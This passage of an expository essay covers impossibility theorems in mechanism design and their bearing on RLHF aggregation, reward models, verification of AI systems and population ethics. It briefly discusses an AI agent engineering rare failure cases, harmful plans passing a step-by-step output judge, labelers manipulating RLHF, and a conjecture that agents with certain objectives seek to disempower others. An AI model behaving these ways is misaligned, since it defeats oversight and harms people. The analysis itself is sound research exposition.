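compared with an optimum of ½, so the ratio is 3/2.

If the resident at 1 now exaggerates by a distance d, the midpoint moves d/2 closer. Because the midpoint has probability ½, this reduces the resident's expected distance by d/4, but the rightmost point, which has probability ¼, moves d farther away and adds d/4 back. Once the midpoint has passed the resident's home, exaggerating further only increases the expected distance. Understating the location moves both points away.

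Procaccia and Tennenholtz also proved that no randomized strategy-proof rule can do better. With residents at 0 and 1, at least one of them must expect the facility to be ½ or more away. Suppose it is the resident at 1. If this resident reports 2 instead, the facility's expected distance from 1 must still be at least ½, since otherwise the resident would gain by lying. Now suppose this resident actually lives at 2. Placing the facility at the midpoint, 1, gives a greatest distance of 1, which is the smallest possible, and any distance between the facility and the midpoint adds to it. The expected greatest distance is therefore at least 3/2.

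The improvement from 2 to 3/2 depends on people caring only about expected distance, an assumption the median rule doesn't need. Suppose the resident at 1 finds half a kilometer almost as bad as a whole one, with costs of 0.8 and 1 respectively. Reporting honestly has an expected cost of ¼ · 1 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.65. Reporting 2 puts the facility either at the resident's location or a full kilometer away, with equal chances, for an expected cost of 0.5. Lying therefore benefits the resident, even though these preferences are still single-peaked. It also benefits anyone who learns, before reporting, that the draw has selected the midpoint.

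A universally strategy-proof rule avoids both problems by randomly choosing one of several deterministic strategy-proof rules, with probabilities that don't depend on the reports, and then applying it. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) studies such rules for placing two different facilities on a line, at separate sites from a fixed list. For total distance, randomizing lowers the best possible ratio from 7 to somewhere between 2.5 and 3. For the greatest distance anyone has to travel, the best possible ratio is exactly 3 with or without randomization.

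With a single facility, the advantage of randomizing can disappear as the number of dimensions grows. Locations can also stand for opinions on several issues, with one dimension per issue. Always building at the same person's location still guarantees a ratio of at most 2. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, proved that with enough people and enough dimensions, every randomized strategy-proof rule has a ratio arbitrarily close to 2, even when people care only about expected distance.

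### When chance adds nothing

Two heirs both want their aunt's clock. Each knows only their own value for it and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The executor could toss a coin or use a deterministic rule. Under the rule, the executor asks both heirs for their values, adds them, and subtracts 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The first heir gets the clock if the result is below 50, and the second heir gets it otherwise. Whatever one heir reports, their uncertainty about the other's value leaves them an even chance of getting the clock, as a coin toss would, so neither has anything to gain by lying.

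Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms*, proved that a deterministic substitute exists for a very wide class of randomized mechanisms. They assume the following:

- There are at least two participants, all risk-neutral, and a finite number of options.
- Each participant's private information is independent of the others', and no single value of it has positive probability.
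- Payoffs are separable, meaning that each participant's payoff is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies something that depends on their own information by something that depends on the others'.
- Honesty only has to be best on average, given what each participant believes about the others.

Given their own information, each participant has the same chance of every outcome and the same expected utility under the deterministic mechanism as under the randomized one, and the expected total surplus is also the same. So under these conditions, an impossibility theorem about what participants can expect from deterministic mechanisms also covers randomized ones. For certain auctions of several items, an earlier result showed that randomizing could multiply the maximum revenue by at most 33.75. Chen and colleagues showed that it doesn't raise the maximum revenue at all.

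The coin can be replaced only under certain conditions. If the second heir finds out that the first will report $30, reporting $40 secures the clock, so honesty is no longer the best choice against every possible report. Chen and colleagues give an auction example in which no equivalent mechanism is both deterministic and strategy-proof. With only one participant, there is no one else's information to replace the coin, and a seller with several goods and a single buyer can sometimes earn more by offering lotteries. The buyer's value for one good can't serve as the coin for another, because the buyer controls both reports. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the exact substitute, which would be useful because participants can't tell from a single draw whether someone has rigged a lottery.

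Whether randomizing helps can depend on the number of options. Karmokar and colleagues consider voters who choose a shortlist from which a later procedure picks the winner. If voters may have their own views about which listed options are likely to win, randomizing produces only random dictatorships. If they regard all listed options as equally likely to win, the deterministic rules that are strategy-proof and respect unanimity list the favorites of one or two fixed voters. Randomizing then usually adds only lotteries over these rules, except with exactly three options and at least four voters, when it also allows other rules.

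Dropping a condition can therefore lead to a nearly identical theorem, with a random dictator in place of a dictator. Anyone who tries to escape an impossibility theorem, by drawing lots among voters or building an AI agent that chooses at random, has to check which impossibilities still hold for the larger class of designs.

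## Changing what is assumed about behavior

A strategy-proof mechanism makes honesty the best choice whatever the other participants do, so its designer can assume very little about how people behave. Stronger assumptions often let a designer achieve more. Game theorists call an assumption about behavior of this kind a solution concept. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's strategy is best given what the others are doing. In a Bayesian equilibrium, people don't know what the others want, and each person's strategy is best on average, given their beliefs about the others.

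### Paying for expected effects on others

Groves mechanisms, the strategy-proof mechanisms that always select the outcome with the highest total value, generally leave a surplus or a deficit. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) that a designer can balance the budget by requiring only that honesty be a Bayesian equilibrium. Their mechanism still selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, but it pays people for the expected effect of their report on others instead of the actual effect.

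Let gᵢ be the total value that the others would get on average, given person i's report, if they were all honest. With n people, person i receives

tᵢ = gᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ.

Person i's report affects only the first term, so honest reporting is best for the same reason as in a Groves mechanism, but only on average. The payments sum to zero because the other n − 1 people share the cost of each gᵢ equally.

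Suppose two neighbors are deciding whether to pave a shared lane. Paving has a net value of either $300 or −$100 to each, and each thinks the other is equally likely to have either value. They should pave unless both values are −$100. If one neighbor reports $300, they pave whatever the other reports, which gives the other an average of ½ · $300 − ½ · $100 = $100. If one reports −$100, they pave only if the other wants to, which gives the other an average of ½ · $300 = $150. When the reports differ, the neighbor who reported $300 therefore pays the other the $50 difference between these averages. When the reports agree, nobody pays. A neighbor who values paving at $300 expects $300 − ½ · $50 = $275 from reporting honestly and only ½ · ($300 + $50) = $175 from reporting −$100.

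Bayesian mechanisms have a smaller advantage over strategy-proof ones than it seems. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2012) considers risk-neutral people whose values depend linearly on a single private number, independent of everyone else's. It shows that any mechanism that makes honesty a Bayesian equilibrium in this setting has a strategy-proof counterpart with the same expected total surplus and the same expected payoff for each participant. For the lane, the counterpart pays each neighbor whatever the other gets from the paving and charges both a flat $125. A neighbor with a value of $300 again expects $275. But this budget balances only on average. If both neighbors want the lane, someone else has to supply $350, and if neither does, $250 leaves the group. So the only gain from the weaker solution concept here is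 a budget that balances every time. The gain can be larger in other settings, such as when one person's value depends on what another knows.

### An impossibility for buyers and sellers

A neighbor who doesn't want the lane expects to lose by taking part in the expected-externality mechanism. Honesty gives this neighbor ½ · (−$100 + $50) = −$25 on average, compared with $0 if the lane stays as it is. Raising the payment from $50 to $100 solves this, and honesty remains the best choice for both neighbors. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that a sale between one seller and one buyer usually has no such solution.

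They assume that both parties are risk-neutral and know only their own value for the object. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the intervals overlap. No mechanism then meets all of these conditions:

- Honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium.
- Neither party, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands if the buyer values it more than the seller does, and not if the buyer values it less.
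- Nobody else puts in money.

To see why, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. This buyer could copy the report of a buyer with a slightly lower value and get the object about as often while valuing it more. To prevent this, the mechanism must make the buyer's expected gain rise with v at a rate of v, so the expected gain is at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected gain must also average at least 1/6, so together they must gain at least 1/3 on average. Efficient trade produces an average gain of only 1/6, so someone else would have to supply at least another 1/6.

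The parties can close this gap by giving up some trades. Suppose the object changes hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least c. Each party then needs an average of (1 − c)³/6, and trade creates an average of 1/6 − c²/2 + c³/3. At c = ¼, the two parties together need 9/64, which is exactly what trade creates. That is 27/32, or about 84%, of what efficient trade would create. The rule blocks 7 out of 16 worthwhile trades, but only those with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism meeting the other conditions achieves a larger total gain.

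A simple bargaining game achieves this optimum. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, with values scaled from 0 to 1, a seller who values the item at s asks for ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer who values it at b offers ⅔b + 1/12. If the scale represents $0 to $100, a seller who values a lamp at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of $50.

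The theorem assumes that each trader's value can fall anywhere in an interval. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Adding even a tiny chance of every value in between makes full efficiency impossible again. But the fixed price would miss very few worthwhile trades, so the impossibility would hardly matter in practice.

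Changing other assumptions can also avoid impossibility results. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop quasi-linear utility and show that two people can trade efficiently if their utility doesn't respond too strongly to their private information. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that when several assets are for sale, getting people to participate can cost less if one seller owns different assets that can substitute for each other than if the assets are all alike.

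Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, drop the assumption that people's private information is independent. If at least three people have correlated private information and nobody has too many possible types, efficient and voluntary mechanisms with a balanced budget almost always exist. These mechanisms build on the older idea of checking people's reports against each other with bets on which an honest person expects to break even and a liar expects to lose.

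### When the designer doesn't know the beliefs

Such bets work only if the designer has the probabilities right, and the payments for the lane have the same weakness. The $50 figure depends on each neighbor giving the other an even chance of wanting the lane. A neighbor who wants it and is more than 5/6 sure that the other does too will do better by reporting −$100, since the two will probably pave it anyway. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call their independence condition "very restrictive" because it implies that everybody's beliefs are common knowledge. They also prove that a weaker condition is enough when each person has finitely many possible types, but the designer still has to know people's beliefs.

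The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theorists should rely less on such common knowledge. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris took up this criticism in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) by asking what a mechanism can achieve if it must work whatever the participants believe. According to Börgers and Smith, Bergemann and Morris found that this requirement leads back to dominant strategies in many settings, including those where the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of preferences. In these settings, changing the assumption about behavior no longer avoids the impossibility result.

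Börgers and Smith assume nothing about voters' beliefs, but they let votes depend on those beliefs. They look for a voting rule that improves on random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favorite. Their rule lets voters list acceptable compromises, and any voter can get at least the expected utility of random dictatorship by accepting only their own favorite. So whatever voters believe, none of them expects to do worse. If all voters know that they all prefer some compromise to random dictatorship, the rule also has an equilibrium in which they choose that compromise. The proof covers every model of beliefs with finitely many types, but Börgers and Smith leave open whether the result extends to all infinite ones.

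The guarantee applies to what voters expect, and the actual outcome may disappoint them. A voter may accept a compromise because the other voter's favorite is probably one the first voter dislikes. If that favorite turns out to be the compromise itself, the first voter would have done better under random dictatorship. Börgers and Smith prove that, under a mild condition on equilibria, no rule can improve on random dictatorship if we judge it by voters' actual preferences instead of their expectations. Still, the rule shows that a designer can change the solution concept without knowing what people believe.

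### Participants who know one another

The members of a small committee may know one another's preferences even if the designer of their voting rule does not. If there are at least three members, the designer can ask each of them to report everyone's preferences and can ignore a single dissenter. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can change the result alone. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to tell the same lie, for the same reason. Theorists who study Nash implementation therefore require that every equilibrium lead to an outcome the designer considers acceptable.

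*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, by the economist Eric Maskin (circulated from 1977, published in 1999), shows when this is possible. The main condition is monotonicity, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable after preferences change, as long as nobody now prefers an alternative to it that they didn't prefer before. The condition is necessary because such a change gives nobody a new reason to depart from the equilibrium that produced the option.

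Plurality voting isn't monotonic. In the earlier example with nine voters, A wins with four first places against three for B and two for C. The two voters who rank C first rank A last. If they come to prefer B to C, A doesn't fall relative to any other option, but B now wins. Therefore, no mechanism can implement plurality voting in Nash equilibrium.

With at least three people, monotonicity is sufficient if we also require that an option be acceptable whenever all but at most one person rank it first. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, describe a mechanism that proves this. Each person announces everyone's preferences and an outcome. If they all agree and the outcome is acceptable for those preferences, it takes effect. A lone dissenter can get a different outcome, but only one that is no better for them under the preferences the others announced. If everyone tells the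 same lie and it leads to an unacceptable outcome, monotonicity implies that somebody really prefers another outcome that would be no better for them if the lie were true. That person can dissent and get it, so the lie is not an equilibrium. Each person also announces a number, and in all other disagreements these numbers determine whose chosen outcome takes effect.

Even Maskin's theorem does not give us a good rule that always picks a single winner. If voters may have any strict ranking and at least three options can win, a single-winner rule can be monotonic only if it is dictatorial. Nash implementation therefore helps only designers who will accept several possible outcomes in some situations and let the participants' behavior determine which one occurs.

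Maskin and Sjostrom also warn that a planner can't choose a solution concept just because it is convenient. In experiments, people's behavior depends on the game and even on how the strategies are labeled. The assumption that people will reach an equilibrium is therefore an empirical claim that the designer has to be able to defend.

### When almost is enough

A designer who can tolerate a small chance of a wrong outcome hardly needs monotonicity. Abreu and Sen (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule virtually implementable if, for any margin of error, there is a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are within that margin of the rule's. They proved that, with at least three people and mild restrictions on preferences, this holds for every rule that depends only on how people rank the outcomes, including lotteries.

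In the plurality example, suppose we replace a certain win for A with a lottery that gives A a 98% chance and B and C 1% each. The two voters who changed their ranking used to prefer this lottery to one that gives C's 1% to B, and now they prefer the second lottery. Monotonicity therefore no longer requires the rule to keep the first. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (1992) gets a similar result without relying on Nash equilibrium. It assumes only that people discard any strategy that is worse than some other strategy whatever the others do, then repeat this with the strategies that remain.

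But when people don't know one another's preferences, *Virtual Bayesian Implementation* shows that even approximating a target rule requires honesty to be at least as good as lying on average. If rules that meet this condition come arbitrarily close to the target, the target meets it too. For the same reason, settling for almost every worthwhile trade in the uniform case doesn't get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The required subsidy stays close to 1/6 until we give up a substantial share of the trades.

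The demand for honesty can also be approximate. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) requires only that the average gain from lying shrink toward zero as the number of participants grows, when the others' reports come from a fixed probability distribution. In an auction of many identical bonds where every winner pays the highest losing bid, a bidder who wants two bonds may gain by bidding low for the second, because this can reduce the price of the first. With thousands of bidders, that bid will almost never set the price. If winners pay their own bids instead, a bidder who values a bond at $100 and expects $90 to be enough gains by bidding just over $90 rather than $100, however many others there are. So only the first auction is strategy-proof in the large.

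Large numbers also help with trade. A later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But large numbers can make public goods harder to provide. Kosenok and Severinov cite a theorem by Mailath and Postlewaite that if participation is voluntary and the budget has to balance, the probability of providing the good falls to zero as the group grows. Each person has little influence on whether the group provides the good, so they have little reason to admit to valuing it.

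The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that somebody can gain by lying in at least one combination of ballots, so a designer might try to make such cases extremely rare. *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often* (2008), by Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan, gives a lower bound on how common they are for voting rules that choose among three options and treat all options alike. Suppose every combination of ballots is equally likely and the rule differs from every dictatorship in at least a share ε of cases. Then a random lie by a random voter succeeds with a probability of at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters. Later work by Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz extended the result to more options and to rules that favor some of them.

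This bound shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than the number of possible ballot combinations grows. A hundred voters can rank three options in 6¹⁰⁰ combinations, so even one in a million would be an enormous number. The theorem doesn't rule out the median rule for single-peaked preferences, because with many voters, only a tiny share of combinations have everyone's preferences single-peaked along the same line. The theorem also counts opportunities to gain without measuring the size of the gains.

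Whether almost satisfying a condition is enough therefore depends on how much harm exceptions do and how they arise. In the large bond auction, the possible gain is hardly worth the effort of calculating it. In a close election, a lie can matter a great deal to voters who could tip the result, and they may learn from polls that they have the chance. A small share of bad cases is reassuring only if the cases arise by chance. An AI agent that misbehaves in one situation out of a million might be safe if it can't influence which situations it meets, but not if it can bring about the exceptions itself.

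## Impossibility theorems about combining human feedback and verifying AI systems

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people called labelers compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. If labelers disagree because their values differ, fitting the reward model combines their preferences into a single ranking, much as a voting rule does.

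### Arrow's theorem and RLHF

Arrow's theorem applies to procedures of this kind. With three or more options, no procedure that turns every combination of individual rankings into a transitive collective ranking can respect unanimity, avoid a dictator and satisfy independence all at once. Independence means that the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

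*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a similar theorem holds for procedures that only choose a winner, so it doesn't help much that a language model only has to give one response.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model with RLHF while treating all labelers equally. The theorem doesn't establish that much. The Borda count, for example, treats everyone equally and respects unanimity, and the only one of Arrow's conditions it violates is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

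Standard reward models make the same choice, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The usual model assumes that a random labeler prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards, the best fit makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. Since a response's predicted win rate rises with its reward, the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, which is the Borda count.

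*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a color. Two rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red earns the highest reward although three of the five people put blue first. Without green, blue would win by three to two.

Everyone in this example ranks green just below red, so green could stand for a clumsier paraphrase of the same answer. Language models produce many such near-copies, and the number of copies in the training data can change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses close to many others, but developers then have to specify what counts as close. Most systems don't need full independence, though developers have good reason to want the weaker condition of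 protection against near-copies.

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. When any preferences are allowed, no rule can both respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide a private matter. Mishra infers that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce this conflict, because one of the statements meets every condition. A variant of Sen's original example does produce it.

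Suppose Ida and Max share an office assistant that can put crude jokes in only Ida's answers, only Max's, or nobody's. Ida likes "nobody" best, but would rather get the jokes herself than let Max enjoy them. Max likes "only Ida" best and "nobody" least. If each decides about their own answers, Ida's decision puts "nobody" above "only Ida", and Max's puts "only Max" above "nobody". But both prefer "only Ida" to "only Max", so every option loses to another.

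The conflict arises because the rule counts what Ida and Max want for each other. A developer can ignore those wishes and let each user choose the tone of their own answers. Then only Max gets the jokes. This violates unanimity, but few people would call it a failure of alignment. Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users, which similarly drops the requirement that one model suit everyone.

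### A preference cycle

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also give an example of a three-person cycle like Condorcet's. Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one.

No reward model can match these majorities, because it would have to score red above blue, blue above green, and green above red. Each color wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, which is half overall. The best fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

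With a finite sample, one color will come out slightly ahead by chance, and training can magnify the difference. In the standard setup, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly the developers push toward high rewards. If all three colors start with equal chances, red's reward is 0.05 higher than the others' and β is 100, the trained model answers "red" about 99% of the time.

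Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each response) that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. A policy's score against a rival is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response to the rival's. The method doesn't use a reward model. Developers approximate it by having the language model compete with versions of itself.

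For a single prompt with finitely many responses, the result is a maximal lottery, meaning that no other lottery beats it on average in these comparisons. In the example, it gives each color a one-third chance, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the model instead output "red" half the time and each other color a quarter of the time, a rival that always output "green" would win with probability ½ · ⅔ + ¼ · ½ + ¼ · ⅓ = 13/24.

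Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried both methods on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons. When preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF policy always gave the same color, which happened to be green in that run. The policy trained to approximate a maximal lottery gave each color about a third of the time. With the five voters from the earlier example, the RLHF policy switched from blue to red when green was added, while the maximal lottery policy nearly always chose blue, whether or not green was available.

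Maximal lotteries give up the requirement that the collective ranking be transitive. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) observes that Arrow-type impossibilities all involve some form of transitivity, although a best option can exist without it. The majority preference among the three colors remains circular, but some lottery over them is not beaten by any other lottery. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the equilibrium policy randomizes exactly when no single response beats every other by majority.

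Randomizing has drawbacks, though. Whichever color the model names, two of the three people would have preferred some other color. Two users who ask the same question may also get different answers, which is harmless for colors but could be a problem for legal advice. Since maximal lotteries respect unanimity without being random dictatorships, Gibbard's theorem implies that some labelers can gain by lying.

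### Reward models that can't fit every ranking

Real reward models can't set each response's reward independently, because they also have to score responses that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear models, which describe each response by its features and compute the reward as a weighted sum of them. The paper shows that such a model can violate unanimity.

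Suppose a linear reward model has two features, length and politeness. For 60% of labelers, an extra unit of length is worth 1 and an extra unit of politeness is worth 2. The other 40% want short answers and don't care about politeness. Three responses have the features (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and a fourth is a near-copy of the first, 0.001 shorter and 0.001 more polite. Everyone prefers the near-copy to the first response. But the best fit to all the comparisons gives length a weight of about 0.2 and politeness about 0.1, so the near-copy gets the lower reward. The two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss.

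Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any training objective from a broad family that includes the standard one, and with any linear rule that considers only which response the majority prefers in each pair. They then construct a rule that always respects unanimity by excluding every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. From the responses that some remaining linear ranking puts first, the rule picks the one that wins the most majority comparisons, and it fills the other places in the same way. If a linear model can express a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

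This impossibility depends on a limited reward model and a particular way of fitting it, and developers can change either. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) keeps linear rewards and proposes a practical algorithm that reduces violations without eliminating them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) keeps the standard kind of training and considers larger reward models and better comparison data. For linear rewards, it proves that unanimity holds if the differences between compared responses are all equally large and are spread evenly across all directions. That condition would rule out the tiny difference in the example, but developers can't expect ordinary data to be so regular.

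### Dishonest labelers and missing information

Labelers who care about the result may also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the worst case, one such labeler can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But with k labelers, a strategy-proof method, meaning one that gives labelers no incentive to misreport, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof turns training problems into elections and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

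Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite response, worth 1 to that labeler and 0 to the others, and a compromise response is worth 0.9 to all ten. A policy that follows one labeler produces an average value of 0.1 across the ten, no matter how the developers choose that labeler.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting the domain and accepting approximate strategy-proofness. They estimate how much each labeler values each feature, take the median for each feature, and choose a policy cautiously to allow for the remaining uncertainty. If each labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies well, the amount a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler.

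They also assume that the policy can set its average level of each feature independently of the others. This is plausible for politeness and length, but not for brevity and thoroughness. Strategy-proofness may matter little when paid labelers compare recipes, but much more when activists compare answers about an election.

Even honest comparisons leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person chooses y over z with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how reliably choices follow utility. If η is 10, someone whose utility for y is 0.5 higher than for z picks y 99.3% of the time. Someone for whom the difference is 1 has twice as much at stake but makes almost the same choices, picking y 99.995% of the time.

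*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes how much average utility a policy can lose in this way. It measures this loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the policy's average utility, in the worst case that fits the data. When η is large and nothing limits how far training can move the model, standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about η. Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that uses a single comparison per person can do better.

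That last condition is often easy to drop. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the distribution of preferences, given some assumptions about its structure. Labelers usually make many comparisons anyway, so developers may only need to record which labeler made each one.

### Rice's theorem and verification

Developers also want to check that a finished system behaves as intended. Rice's theorem (1953) covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

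*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof that no verifier can be correct for every program. Suppose the property to verify is answering every question without ever giving harmful instructions, and program Q has it. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and, if M stops, answers questions exactly as Q does. If M never stops, the new program never answers anything, so it lacks the property. Checking the new program with a perfect verifier would therefore show whether M stops on w, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs and inputs.

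*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) replies that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether we can decide if a machine has a given trait. For instance, we can find out whether a program answers a given question within a million steps by running it for that many steps. The theorem doesn't cover this trait because it concerns how the program runs.

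A more practical reply is that a developer doesn't need a verifier that works for every program, only one useful program with a proof that it is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many programs with the property, although it leaves out many others that may also have it.

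A regulator could similarly require developers to submit a formal proof with each system and reject any system that lacks one. Checking the proof is mechanical. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* argues that no algorithm can certify highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. This regulator gives up completeness, because it would reject some safe systems, but it would never approve an unsafe one if the proof covered the right property.

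Melo and colleagues' main example is a program that is certain to stop. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so in principle we could test every input. For black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible inputs, or more than 10³⁰⁸. It takes less computation to run a second program, a judge, on each output and substitute a harmless standard reply whenever the judge rejects it, so that the combined system never gives an output that the judge would reject.

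The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. A judge can check that an email contains no passwords, but whether the email will mislead its reader depends on facts outside the program. The guarantee can also fail for agents, which call a model repeatedly and may never stop. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also approve every step of a harmful plan. Limiting the number of steps restores decidability, so a procedure for checking the whole run exists, but it may take far too long, and the system may fail the check.

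Rice's theorem doesn't rule out safe systems or proofs that they are safe. The harder problem for current language models is that developers train them instead of assembling them from proven parts, and nobody has precisely defined the property to prove.

### Population ethics and uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems about how to rank populations that differ in size and well-being. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved many of them. One shows that no ranking can meet these four conditions:

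- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of worse-off people such that giving everyone in both groups an equal level in between would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
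- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

Let P be the excellent population that the quality condition guarantees, with everyone at welfare 100, and suppose lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living. Let Q be the population formed by raising everyone in P to 101 and adding a huge number of people at level 1. Dominance addition implies that Q is at least as good as P. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion implies that R, a population of the same size as Q with everyone at level 2, is at least as good as Q. Egalitarian dominance implies that S, a population of the same size with everyone at level 3, is better than R. So S is better than P, but the quality condition requires P to be at least as good as S.

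An AI system with a complete and transitive objective over these populations must therefore violate at least one condition, even if it learned that objective from people. Some philosophers accept a violation, but Eckersley considers this irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which condition to give up. He recommends uncertain objectives for high-stakes systems, such as those that allocate medical resources.

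One version gives up completeness, so the system has no preference between some populations. At least two of the four comparisons must be uncertain, because if the system ranks Q at least as high as P, R at least as high as Q, and S above R, transitivity already settles the fourth comparison by putting S above P.

The other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violating the four conditions add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle with n steps, at least one of the probabilities must be 1/n or more.

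Most AI systems will never have to compare enormous hypothetical populations, so they could do without a ranking of them. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect smaller decisions, such as how a hospital divides money between extending lives and improving them. The most serious objection, which Eckersley also raises, is that a system making such decisions has to act even when it is uncertain. It could ask a person, but people may not know either, and doing nothing is also a choice that affects patients.

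Choosing whichever option is more likely to be better can restore the cycle. Suppose the system gives equal probability to four rankings, each of which violates a different one of the four conditions. It is then 75% confident in each step from P to Q, Q to R, R to S and S back to P. If it faces these choices one at a time, it will go around in a circle, as a majority of Ana, Bob and Carla would with the three colors. If it can choose among all four populations, each has a 25% chance of being the best. Eckersley suggests acting only when one option leads by a sufficient margin and otherwise asking for supervision. The system would then ask when comparing all four populations, but might not when comparing only two.

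Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, whereas agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. The impossibility theorems don't prove either conjecture. An agent that is unsure which of two goals is right may still want to control a power station if electricity would help with both.

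## Money-pump arguments and the dispute over coherence theorems

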